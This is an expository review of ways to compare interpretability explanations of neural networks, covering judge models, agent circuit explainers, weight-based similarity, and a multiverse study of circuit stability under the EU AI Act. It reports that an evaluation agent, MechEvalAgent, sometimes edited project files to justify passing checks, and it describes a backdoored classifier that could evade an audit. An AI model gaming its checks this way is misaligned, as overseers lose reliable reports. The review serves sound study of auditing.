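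The method also assumes that a linear map can relate the activations of similar algorithms. Sun and Toneva say that more flexible comparisons are possible, but a flexible map brings back the risk that the map itself creates the match. Even a linear map can overfit. With 200 sentences and layers of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, an unrestricted linear map could fit one activation vector per sentence exactly. The method reduces this risk by not letting the map lengthen vectors, and measuring the error on new sentences would show how much the map still overfits.

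A more basic problem is that activations may reveal little about how a network computes its outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated non-linear ones. They found that networks can have similar activations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different activations. Robustness to noise in its weights forced a network to use activations specific to its task, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in its inputs did not.

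The first half of this result is less of a problem for Congruity, because Sun and Toneva compare models that already perform the same task. The second half matters more, because two models could follow the same steps but carry different information that never reaches the output, and a linear map could not turn one model's unused information into the other's. A low score may therefore mean only that the models differ in information the explanation leaves out.

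*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends this work to non-linear networks by studying weight changes that leave the network's function the same. It concludes that activations support inferences about a network's computation in some conditions but are fundamentally ambiguous in others.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues because the definitions of similarity differ. The 2026 paper counts two representations as similar only if they are alike in what they preserve about the whole input, and therefore about anything computed from it. A linear fit on a few hundred sentences of one type is a much weaker condition.

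### Other ways to compare models

Researchers could instead compare the models' features directly, but *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders trained on two models produce lists of features with no built-in correspondence. Researchers therefore often use general measures of similarity between activations, which have the same weakness as Congruity's linear fit.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks' weights rather than their activations. Its measure, *tensor similarity*, works only for networks that multiply values together where ordinary networks would apply a step such as setting negative numbers to zero. The output of such a network is a polynomial in its inputs, so its weights determine a table of coefficients. Two networks may store the same polynomial differently, for example if one puts the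 coefficient of $x_1x_2$ in row 1, column 2 and the other puts it in row 2, column 1. The method averages over such arrangements and then takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The result is 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor.

To test it, they trained an image classifier to recognize digits and then gave it a backdoor, so that a small black diamond in the corner made it answer "9". The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 81%. For several measures, they compared the average similarity between versions from the same stage of training (both before or both after the backdoor) with the average between versions from different stages. A larger gap means the measure detects the change more clearly.

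| What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on normal images | 0.09 |
| Behaviour on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Behaviour on images with the diamond gave the largest gap, but an auditor could run that test only if they already knew the trigger. Tensor similarity needed no images. Congruity uses only inputs from the chosen task, so it can miss a backdoor, as the test on normal images did. A developer's updated model could have a congruity score of 1 against the audited version and still contain a backdoor.

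But tensor similarity doesn't test whether two networks share an explanation. Two networks that compute the same function would score 1 even if one adds $a$ and $b$ first and the other adds $b$ and $c$ first. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to decide which parts of the networks match, then apply the measure to those parts. Tensor similarity also doesn't work on ordinary transformers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that any practical measure for those seems to depend on the choice of data, the arrangement of the weights, or both.

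Researchers can test this more directly by intervening across models. In *model stitching*, a researcher feeds one network's activations through a learned map into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) cites evidence that this can succeed even for networks trained on notably different tasks, so success alone is weak evidence that the networks share an explanation. It therefore looks for a map that works in both directions and judges the map partly by its effect on the networks' behaviour. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a map from the parts of one language model to those of another and uses it to predict the second model's circuit. Researchers can then test the match by running the predicted circuit.

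These methods take more work than comparing activations, but they can show that a part of one model has the same function as a part of the other. A researcher with many models could use Congruity to choose promising pairs and then test those pairs with interventions.

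## Matching explanations written in words

Researchers usually report what a component does in a sentence or two, so someone comparing two explanations may have only the text to compare. When AI agents describe hundreds of components, there are too many descriptions to compare by hand, so researchers use a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether two written explanations mean the same thing.

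### Two descriptions of one attention head

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9) is one of the Name Mover Heads in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Haklay and colleagues had an agent investigate it without giving it the experts' description. The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Experts | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the head attends | The recipient's name | The person who is not acting |
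| What it writes | That name | Structural information, not a particular name |
| Why it picks that name | S-Inhibition Heads steer it away from the repeated name | Not explained |
| When it does this | Not stated | Only for people's names, at "to" after an action verb |

The accounts in the first row differ only in wording. The second row looks like a contradiction. Because patching did not transfer a particular name, the agent concluded that the head carries none, but it also wrote that the head makes the attended name the likely next token. In the last two rows, each account covers something the other leaves out, so both could be right. A single yes-or-no verdict leaves out most of these distinctions.

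Reading two descriptions together can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in either one alone. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed features in pairs. One feature was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Each description was accurate, but comparing them showed that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary boundary rather than a concept.

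### Scoring a description by predicted activations

An early automated test compared each description with the network instead of with another description. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every neuron in a GPT-2 model. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 then read a description and predicted how active the neuron would be on a given text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. If the predictions for four words are 0, 8, 0 and 10 and the true values are 0, 6, 1 and 9, the correlation is 0.99.

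One could compare two descriptions in the same way, by predicting activations from each and looking for texts on which the predictions differ. This would show only whether the descriptions agree on when the neuron is active. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations, so they would get the same score.

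*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores of this kind.

### An agent that explains published circuits

Descriptions of circuit components are harder to score, because they cover both when a component is active and what it does for the rest of the circuit. Haklay and colleagues therefore compared an agent's descriptions with published ones for six circuits, which had 8 to 64 components each.

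The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, run activation patching, and use the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output into scores for the next token as if the model ended there. In each round, it proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and read the results. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the agent's descriptions into groups and described each group, without running further experiments.

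The judge was GPT-5. It received one of the agent's descriptions, along with the experts' descriptions of every group in the circuit, and chose the closest match. Haklay and colleagues reported three metrics:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose individual descriptions the judge matches to the right expert group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* uses the agent's description of each group. It is the share of the group's components that belong to the expert group the judge picks, averaged over the agent's groups.
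- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the text. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the agent's groups with the experts' groups, one to one, so that as many components as possible are in matching groups. The metric is the share of components that are.

The last two can differ a lot. Suppose the experts list three Name Mover Heads and four S-Inhibition Heads, and the agent makes three groups:

| Agent's group | Name Movers in it | S-Inhibition Heads in it | Judge's match |
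|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | Name Movers |
| B | 1 | 3 | S-Inhibition |
| C | 0 | 1 | S-Inhibition |

Cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/2, 3/4 and 1/1, or 92%. For component assignment accuracy, the algorithm pairs A with the Name Movers and B with the S-Inhibition Heads. Group C has no match, so only five of the seven heads count as correct, or 71%. An agent that correctly divided the S-Inhibition Heads into two kinds would score lower for the same reason. A low assignment accuracy may therefore mean that the agent chose a finer level of detail.

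Haklay and colleagues analysed each circuit three times and grouped the components five times per analysis. The agent's explanations were competitive with the experts' but usually did not match them perfectly. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass without further experiments, did about as well.

The extra experiments may still have been useful. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of prompt, for example by replacing the people in an IOI sentence with companies. The experts' descriptions don't cover such cases, so the agent could get no credit for what it learned there.

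The scores also need a baseline. In the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, experts put 40 of the 64 heads in one group, so matching every description to that group would give a component functionality accuracy of 62.5%. In another circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the experts put only attention heads in one group and only MLP blocks in the other. Anyone who knows which kind of component a description refers to can match it correctly without understanding the description.

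### False disagreement and false agreement

When an agent and an expert disagree, the expert may be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a "previous-token" head. The agent did not find that pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head may still behave as labelled on most IOI sentences, but the label is too broad to describe its behaviour in general.

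The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. A single published description covers all 40 heads in the largest group, which supposedly find the right object and copy it to the output. One of these heads attended most strongly to the right object on 90% of 500 prompts, and another on only 2%. An accurate description of the second head would count as an error when matched against the published one.

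Agreement with a published explanation can be misleading too. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. For five of the six expert groups, it correctly listed all 16 heads, and its only mistake was adding two heads to the Duplicate Token Heads. An agent with this knowledge could reproduce the published explanation even if its experiments had failed.

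This was not apparent from the agent's work. The agent never mentioned recognizing the task, it mostly used its own terms, and its results did not match the paper perfectly. However, one description from the one-pass system used the published term "name mover".

The judge, GPT-5, had also learned about the circuit, but less accurately. In its description from memory, a negative head lowers the repeated name's score, whereas the experts found that it lowers the right answer's score. If a description includes the head's number, a judge could match it from memory without using the rest of the description, or reject a correct description because the judge's memory is wrong.

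Even an unfamiliar circuit may be easy to guess. Claude did not recognize the box-tracking circuit, but from one example prompt it proposed that early heads link objects to boxes, later heads identify the box in question, and the last heads retrieve the object. This broadly matches what the experts had found. There are few sensible ways to do such a task, so a general description can match the experts' explanation without any evidence from the network.

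To see how much the systems relied on their experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the IOI results with a randomly shuffled copy. Accuracy fell substantially only when the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture. The fall shows that memory alone did not produce the scores. Accuracy may have held below that point because the systems recovered the pattern from the noisy data, or because they filled it in from memory. Recovery would be possible even with 60% noise. If a head gives a name 0.8 of its attention, the name would still get about 0.32 in the mixture, while a random token would get about 0.48. The random token changes from prompt to prompt, so the name would stand out over many prompts.

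### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose checking groupings by swapping the weights of two heads, which requires neither experts nor a judge. If the heads perform the same function, the swap should leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged.

They make two separate exchanges for each pair of heads. One swaps the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and the other swaps the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. After each swap, they measure how far the probabilities for the next token have moved. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

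$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after a swap, and is 0 if they are identical. *KQ* stands for the first swap and *OV* for the second. Haklay and colleagues averaged over 40 prompts.

A *silhouette score* then measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

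$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads in each circuit. Its last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between the silhouette score and component assignment accuracy, which is 1 if both rank the systems' groupings in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

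| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent (mean) | One pass (mean) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups scored better than random ones in every circuit, so the distance reflects something about what the heads do. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to be closer to the experts'. The exception is Pythia-160M, perhaps because four of its seven expert groups each contain only one head, which has no other group members to be close to.

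But the experts' scores are low for a scale that goes up to 1. For acronyms, the best groupings from both systems scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. Either those groupings are better than the published one or the measure is too crude to rank good groupings, and we can't tell which from the score.

Another weakness of the distance is that two heads that barely affect the output will appear close whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. GPT-2 small's backup heads would probably look alike for this reason. The test also does not check the descriptions, so a tight group can have a completely wrong one. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It is best suited to choosing between several groupings of the same heads.

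### Descriptions of circuits with known programs

Researchers can avoid both unreliable experts and memorized answers by testing agents on networks whose algorithms they chose themselves. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers for this purpose, nearly all of them from short RASP programs. They trained the networks to match the programs under intervention, as Sun and Toneva did, but also penalized a network if changing any part outside the intended circuit affected its output. Without that penalty, a network can pass every test on the intended parts even if other parts also help compute its output.

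InterpBench has no written descriptions of its circuit components, and Gupta and colleagues note that it isn't suited to testing such descriptions. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) added descriptions for 84 circuits with 163 components in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, and called the result AgenticInterpBench. They left out IOI because agents might remember it.

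Each component has a description at two levels of detail. The coarse one is a tag:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP block | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP block | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | MLP block | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, for example by counting | Attention head | 32 |
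| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

The finer description is a short note on what the component does in its particular task. For example, one network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its MLP block is an indicator, described in the note as marking whether each token is "x". An attention head, the aggregator, then averages the marks.

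Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it with an intervention. If the test fails, it proposes another hypothesis, up to three in all. It receives the tags only after it has finished investigating, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

In one case, HyVE correctly described the attention head above as computing the running fraction, but added that it attends mainly to the positions with an "x". The head actually attends equally to all positions so far, so it averages 0, 1 and 0 to get 1/3. A head that attended mainly to the "x" would give a result close to 1. The tag "aggregator" fits both versions, so the mistake is visible only in the note. The raters gave this description half marks.

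Khan and colleagues tried four language models as the basis for HyVE:

| Model | Correct tags | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Correct descriptions of the whole task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could get 64% without running any experiments. Every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP block has one of the other three tags, so calling all heads aggregators and all MLP blocks mappers would be right for 104 of the 163 components. Qwen did barely better than this. The scores for the notes separate Qwen from the other models much more clearly.

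### How well the judges agreed with people

Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each note as wrong, partly correct or correct, and each task description as right or wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores, because they considered accepting a false claim worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. This can't correct a mistake that both judges make, but it limits the effect of a judge favouring text from its own model. Each judge rated its own model's task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

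To check the judges, two people rated 68 notes and 40 task descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. For ratings with three levels, the version they used counts ratings one level apart as partial agreement.

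| What they rated | Between the two people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on components | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Plans for testing a hypothesis | 0.37 | 0.44 |

On the notes, where the raters had a correct answer to compare with, the judges therefore agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. People often disagreed about whether an experiment would really test a hypothesis, and Khan and colleagues did not use the judges' ratings of the plans as a main result. A good kappa on one question does not show that the same judge is reliable on another.

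Even when the text is judged accurately, the result reveals little about how an agent arrived at it. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from HyVE, the quality of Claude's notes fell from 0.58 to 0.51, while the quality of GPT-5.4's fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did, but it ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

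A trained language model was a harder test. In a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, people rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and none wrong. Gemini, which had the best notes on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. This is only one circuit, but the result suggests that a high benchmark score is not enough reason to trust an agent's descriptions of a real model.

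### Checking explanations against code and data

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that an ordinary judge model can't collect evidence beyond the material it receives. The alternative is a judge that can run its own checks. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a judge of this kind for interpretability research (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026). It reads a project's plan and report, runs the code, repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, and tries the finding on new inputs or another model. It then answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

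The test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 projects, ten by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. Three of the paper's authors answered the same checklist, one author per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with these experts on more than 80% of the answers. It found 67 of the 87 problems they found, plus 51 they had missed. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, did no better than tossing a coin, agreeing with the experts about 45% of the time.

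A judge comparing texts would miss some of the problems. In one project, an AI agent tried to reproduce the IOI circuit and reported that its result "strongly supports" the published hypothesis. That conclusion would closely match the paper by Wang and colleagues, but the circuit the agent tested kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than keeping none. In another project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention.

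MechEvalAgent tended not to fail a project when the checklist was ambiguous, and in early runs it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and ran each evaluation three times, counting an item as passed only if it passed every time. The experts also found 20 problems that it missed, such as an average effect that came from only one of the tasks. A check like this can show that an explanation is supported by sound evidence, but someone still has to decide whether two explanations agree.

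### A protocol for using a judge model

These studies suggest the following steps for comparing two written explanations.

1. Split each explanation into separate claims about where the component reads from, what it writes, how this affects the output, and which inputs the claim covers.

2. Have the judge mark each claim as shared, contradicted, or missing from the other explanation. If the judge has to choose from a list of descriptions, include "none of these". Otherwise even a wrong description will match something.

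3. Remove head numbers, published names such as "Name Mover", and anything that identifies the author. Then ask the judge, and the model that wrote the explanation, what they know about the circuit without showing them any results. If either can recall the published account, a match with that account is weak evidence.

4. Run the same judge on some controls, such as descriptions of the wrong component and descriptions that a model wrote from the prompts alone. A genuine match should score clearly higher than both, and higher than always choosing the most common label.

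5. Use judges from at least two developers, run each several times with the explanations in a different order, and keep the lowest score. Reword the explanations as well, since a change of wording alone should not change the verdict. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored three paraphrases of each description, but the same model wrote and scored them. A different model should write the paraphrases.

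6. Have two people rate a random sample, and report their agreement with each other and with the judge on the same question. They should look at the evidence before they see any suggested answer. In *DECODE*, one expert read a summary of several models' descriptions first, then searched the examples for that pattern and found few that fitted.

7. Check the code and data behind both explanations, and test the contradicted claims with interventions. For head 9.9, one could copy its output from a sentence whose answer is "Anna" into one whose answer is "Mary". If the head writes a particular name, the score for "Anna" should rise. If it writes only structural information, the score should not change much.

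## Whether two auditors would file the same explanation

Two auditors who study the same model with the same software still have to choose the software's settings, such as how to score a circuit and how large the circuit can be. Mahale measured how often these choices change the explanation. The study concerns explanations that a company might include in the documentation required by the European Union's AI Act, although the Act requires less than Mahale suggests.

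### What the EU AI Act requires

The *provider* of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, must write technical documentation that lets authorities and outside assessors check whether the system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents. Two items concern explanations:

- Point 2(b) covers the system's design, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, and what the system optimizes for.
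- Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including technical measures that help with "the interpretation of the outputs of AI systems by the deployers". A *deployer* is an organization that uses the system.

Neither point mentions circuits. A provider could probably satisfy point 2(b) by describing the system's design and training goal. The measures in point 2(e) are for the system's users, who would get little help from a list of attention heads. The words "by the deployers" show who the measures are for, but Mahale's quotation of the point leaves them out.

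The stability of circuits therefore matters under Annex IV only if providers choose to use circuits as evidence. If they do, assessors will have little basis for judging them, because Annex IV requires providers to describe why their performance metrics are appropriate, but not why their method of explaining the system is.

Article 86 creates a separate duty for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. They can do so if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure.

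The documentation duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. It did not change the wording of Annex IV or Article 86. The Act's general start date also stayed the same (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
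|---|---|---|
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Document high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Document high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers | 2 August 2028 |

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. Many existing systems will also be exempt from the documentation duties, because a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the documentation.

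### Earlier evidence that settings matter

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the developers of the circuit discovery method ACDC noted in 2023 that its results depend on the threshold and metric. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied how researchers measure faithfulness. By Mahale's account, they found that apparently minor changes in method had large effects, so a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

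*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treated a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and analysed its variance. In 2026, Lan and colleagues called for auditing standards that would let someone certify findings for safety-critical uses.

Miller and colleagues had varied one kind of choice, whereas Mahale varied seven at once. Mahale used a method from psychology called *multiverse analysis*, in which the researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. The method addresses a problem psychologists had demonstrated in 2011, that researchers who don't disclose how they chose their analysis can make almost any result look significant.

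### One behaviour analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale used the software library released by Miller and colleagues to search GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits. Every option came from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | What the search measures when it ranks edges |
| Ablation operator | 7 | What replaces the activations outside the circuit |
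| Corruption | 4 | How the corrupted prompts differ from the normal ones |
| Metric | 4 | How to score a circuit |
| Threshold | 3 | The cut-off that sets the circuit's size |
| Prompt variant | 2 | Which version of the task's prompts to use |
| Seed | 5 | Which prompts to sample |

A *specification* is one full set of these choices. Only five of the seven ablation operators use corrupted prompts, so operators and corruptions combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. With seven objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, that makes 1,540 circuit searches. Applying four metrics and three thresholds to each gives 18,480 specifications.

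One objective crashed in every search because of an error in the library. Mahale did not fix the error because the software was part of what the study tested. This left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

Mahale then used a fixed rule, written as code, to turn each circuit into a short claim. The main version of the rule classifies each circuit by the layers that dominate it (early, middle or late) and by its size (sparse, moderate or distributed), which gives nine possible claims. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because variation in its answers would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits. Mahale committed to the rule and the criteria for judging the results before the main run.

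### Flip rate, modal share and the filing criterion

Suppose six of ten analyses give the claim "early layers" and four give "late layers". The *modal share* is the share of analyses that give the most common claim, which is 0.6 here. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of analyses that give different claims. Ten analyses form 45 pairs. Both analyses give "early layers" in 15 pairs and "late layers" in 6, and they differ in the other 24, so the flip rate is 24/45, or about 0.53.

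In general, if $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give claim $c$, the modal share $\pi^*$ and the flip rate $F$ are

$$\pi^*=\max_c \frac{n_c}{N},\qquad F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Mahale's *filing criterion* is that a claim is stable enough to file if

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of analyses that may give some other claim. Mahale considered values of 5%, 10% and 20%. Even the loosest of these requires a modal share of 0.8, so the example with six and four fails.

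If eight of the ten analyses resulted in "early", the claim would pass, but the flip rate would still be 16/45, or 0.36, so two auditors who each ran a different one of these analyses, chosen at random, would disagree more than a third of the time. The modal share is the chance that a random analysis matches the most common claim, which is higher than the chance that two random analyses match each other.

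The criterion should require the provider to file the most common claim, but as written it does not. It also doesn't test whether a claim is true or informative, so a trivial claim such as "the model uses its layers" would have a modal share of 1.

### How often the claims differed

The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The maximum is about 89%, which would occur if nine claims were equally common. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", made up only 41.1% of the total, and the next, "late layers, sparse", made up 28.5%.

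Mahale then checked whether making everyone use the same option would solve the problem:

| What Mahale changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same ablation operator | 70.1% |
| Same discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Same threshold | 70.7% |
| Same corruption | 70.9% |
| Same prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Same seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
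| Circuit size left out of the claim and held fixed | 27.1% |

No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, and a standards body could easily standardize the wrong one. The combination of ablation operator and corruption accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either of them lowers the flip rate by only two or three percentage points.

Circuit size affects the claim more than any of the seven choices. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the network's edges, gave the same claim. Mahale's counts imply that it was "early layers, distributed", the most common claim. These circuits account for two-thirds of the analyses that gave it.

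The two most common claims may be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other. The few most important edges could be in late layers while most of the top 10,000 are in early ones. An auditor comparing the two claims would then be comparing explanations at different levels of detail.

The 27.1% figure is therefore a fairer measure of disagreement about location, because it compares only circuits of the same size. But it averages over sizes with very different results. There was no disagreement between same-size circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges. For circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, Mahale's figures imply a flip rate of about 45% for the full claim. An auditor would probably prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but those are the ones on which analysts disagree.

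The searches did better than chance. The discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% for the full claim, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. When size was not held fixed, the random circuits looked more stable, but only because any large random circuit includes every component and so always gives the same claim.

Mahale also wrote a version of the rule for people affected by a decision, which puts first the part of the input that mattered most. This is closer to what Article 86 requires. Its simplest form allows only two claims, but the modal share was only 72.9% and the flip rate was 39.5%. None of the six versions of the rule met the filing criterion, even at the loosest tolerance.

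### Why another study found circuits interchangeable

Half of all pairs of Mahale's circuits shared 4% or less of their edges. That alone doesn't show they work differently, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that worked about equally well on one another's inputs. If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the claims would differ only because each search had found a different one of several equivalent sets of edges.

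Mahale therefore checked whether two circuits got the same prompts right, using measures from Bayat Makou and colleagues. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits with their accuracies would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally unrelated.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

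| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven analytic choices |
| Task | Copying a word, with a smaller study of grammar | IOI |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main test of function | Accuracy on the other conditions' prompts | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right |

Many of Mahale's circuits could barely do the task, which probably also matters. A third of the results were circuits with only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. If a prompt counts as correct when the right name scores higher than the wrong one, that is no better than chance, and there is no reason to expect two such circuits to agree.

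These circuits may have met the threshold because of the metric. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much performance the model loses without the circuit, while *sufficiency* measures how well the circuit performs alone. Ten edges can be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it. If the circuits cannot do the task, we can learn little from their disagreement about how the model does it.

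Low accuracy doesn't explain everything, since kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. But kappa depends on whether two circuits fail on the same prompts. Circuits that are right 95% of the time rarely fail, and two circuits with the same mechanism could fail on different prompts if the replaced activations disrupt them differently. So the low kappa is good evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable on individual prompts, but weak evidence that they use different algorithms. A transfer test limited to circuits that perform the task well would be more informative.

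Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from repeated samples of prompts were interchangeable, and Mahale's study likewise found that the sample of prompts had almost no effect on the flip rate. Changing the method of analysis seems to matter much more than changing the sample.

### How far the result applies

Neither Annex IV nor Article 86 requires anyone to state which layers a model uses. Moving the boundaries between the size classes made little difference to the flip rate, which stayed between 70% and 77%. The result could depend on the kind of claim, however. Circuits in different layers might all follow the three-step IOI algorithm, in which case a claim about the algorithm would be more stable than one about layers. Mahale didn't test claims about the algorithm, and testing them would require someone to interpret each circuit.

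**The discarded specifications.** Just over 52% of the specifications produced no circuit, and the share depended heavily on the metric:

| Metric | Specifications discarded |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence (change in all the output probabilities) | 63% |
| Logit difference | 68% |
| Sufficiency | 78% |

As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The imbalance affects the 59.4% figure even more, because that figure counts only pairs that used the same metric, and about 77% of those pairs used comprehensiveness. It is therefore weak evidence about the other three metrics, and the flip rate could have been higher or lower with a more even mix. The discards are also a practical problem, because an auditor who chose sufficiency would usually have had no circuit to report.

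The study covers one task on one small, old model. A larger model has more components, which leaves more room for disagreement, but Mahale notes that the effect on the flip rate is hard to predict. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M with 924 circuit searches and set the criteria for success, but had not yet run it.

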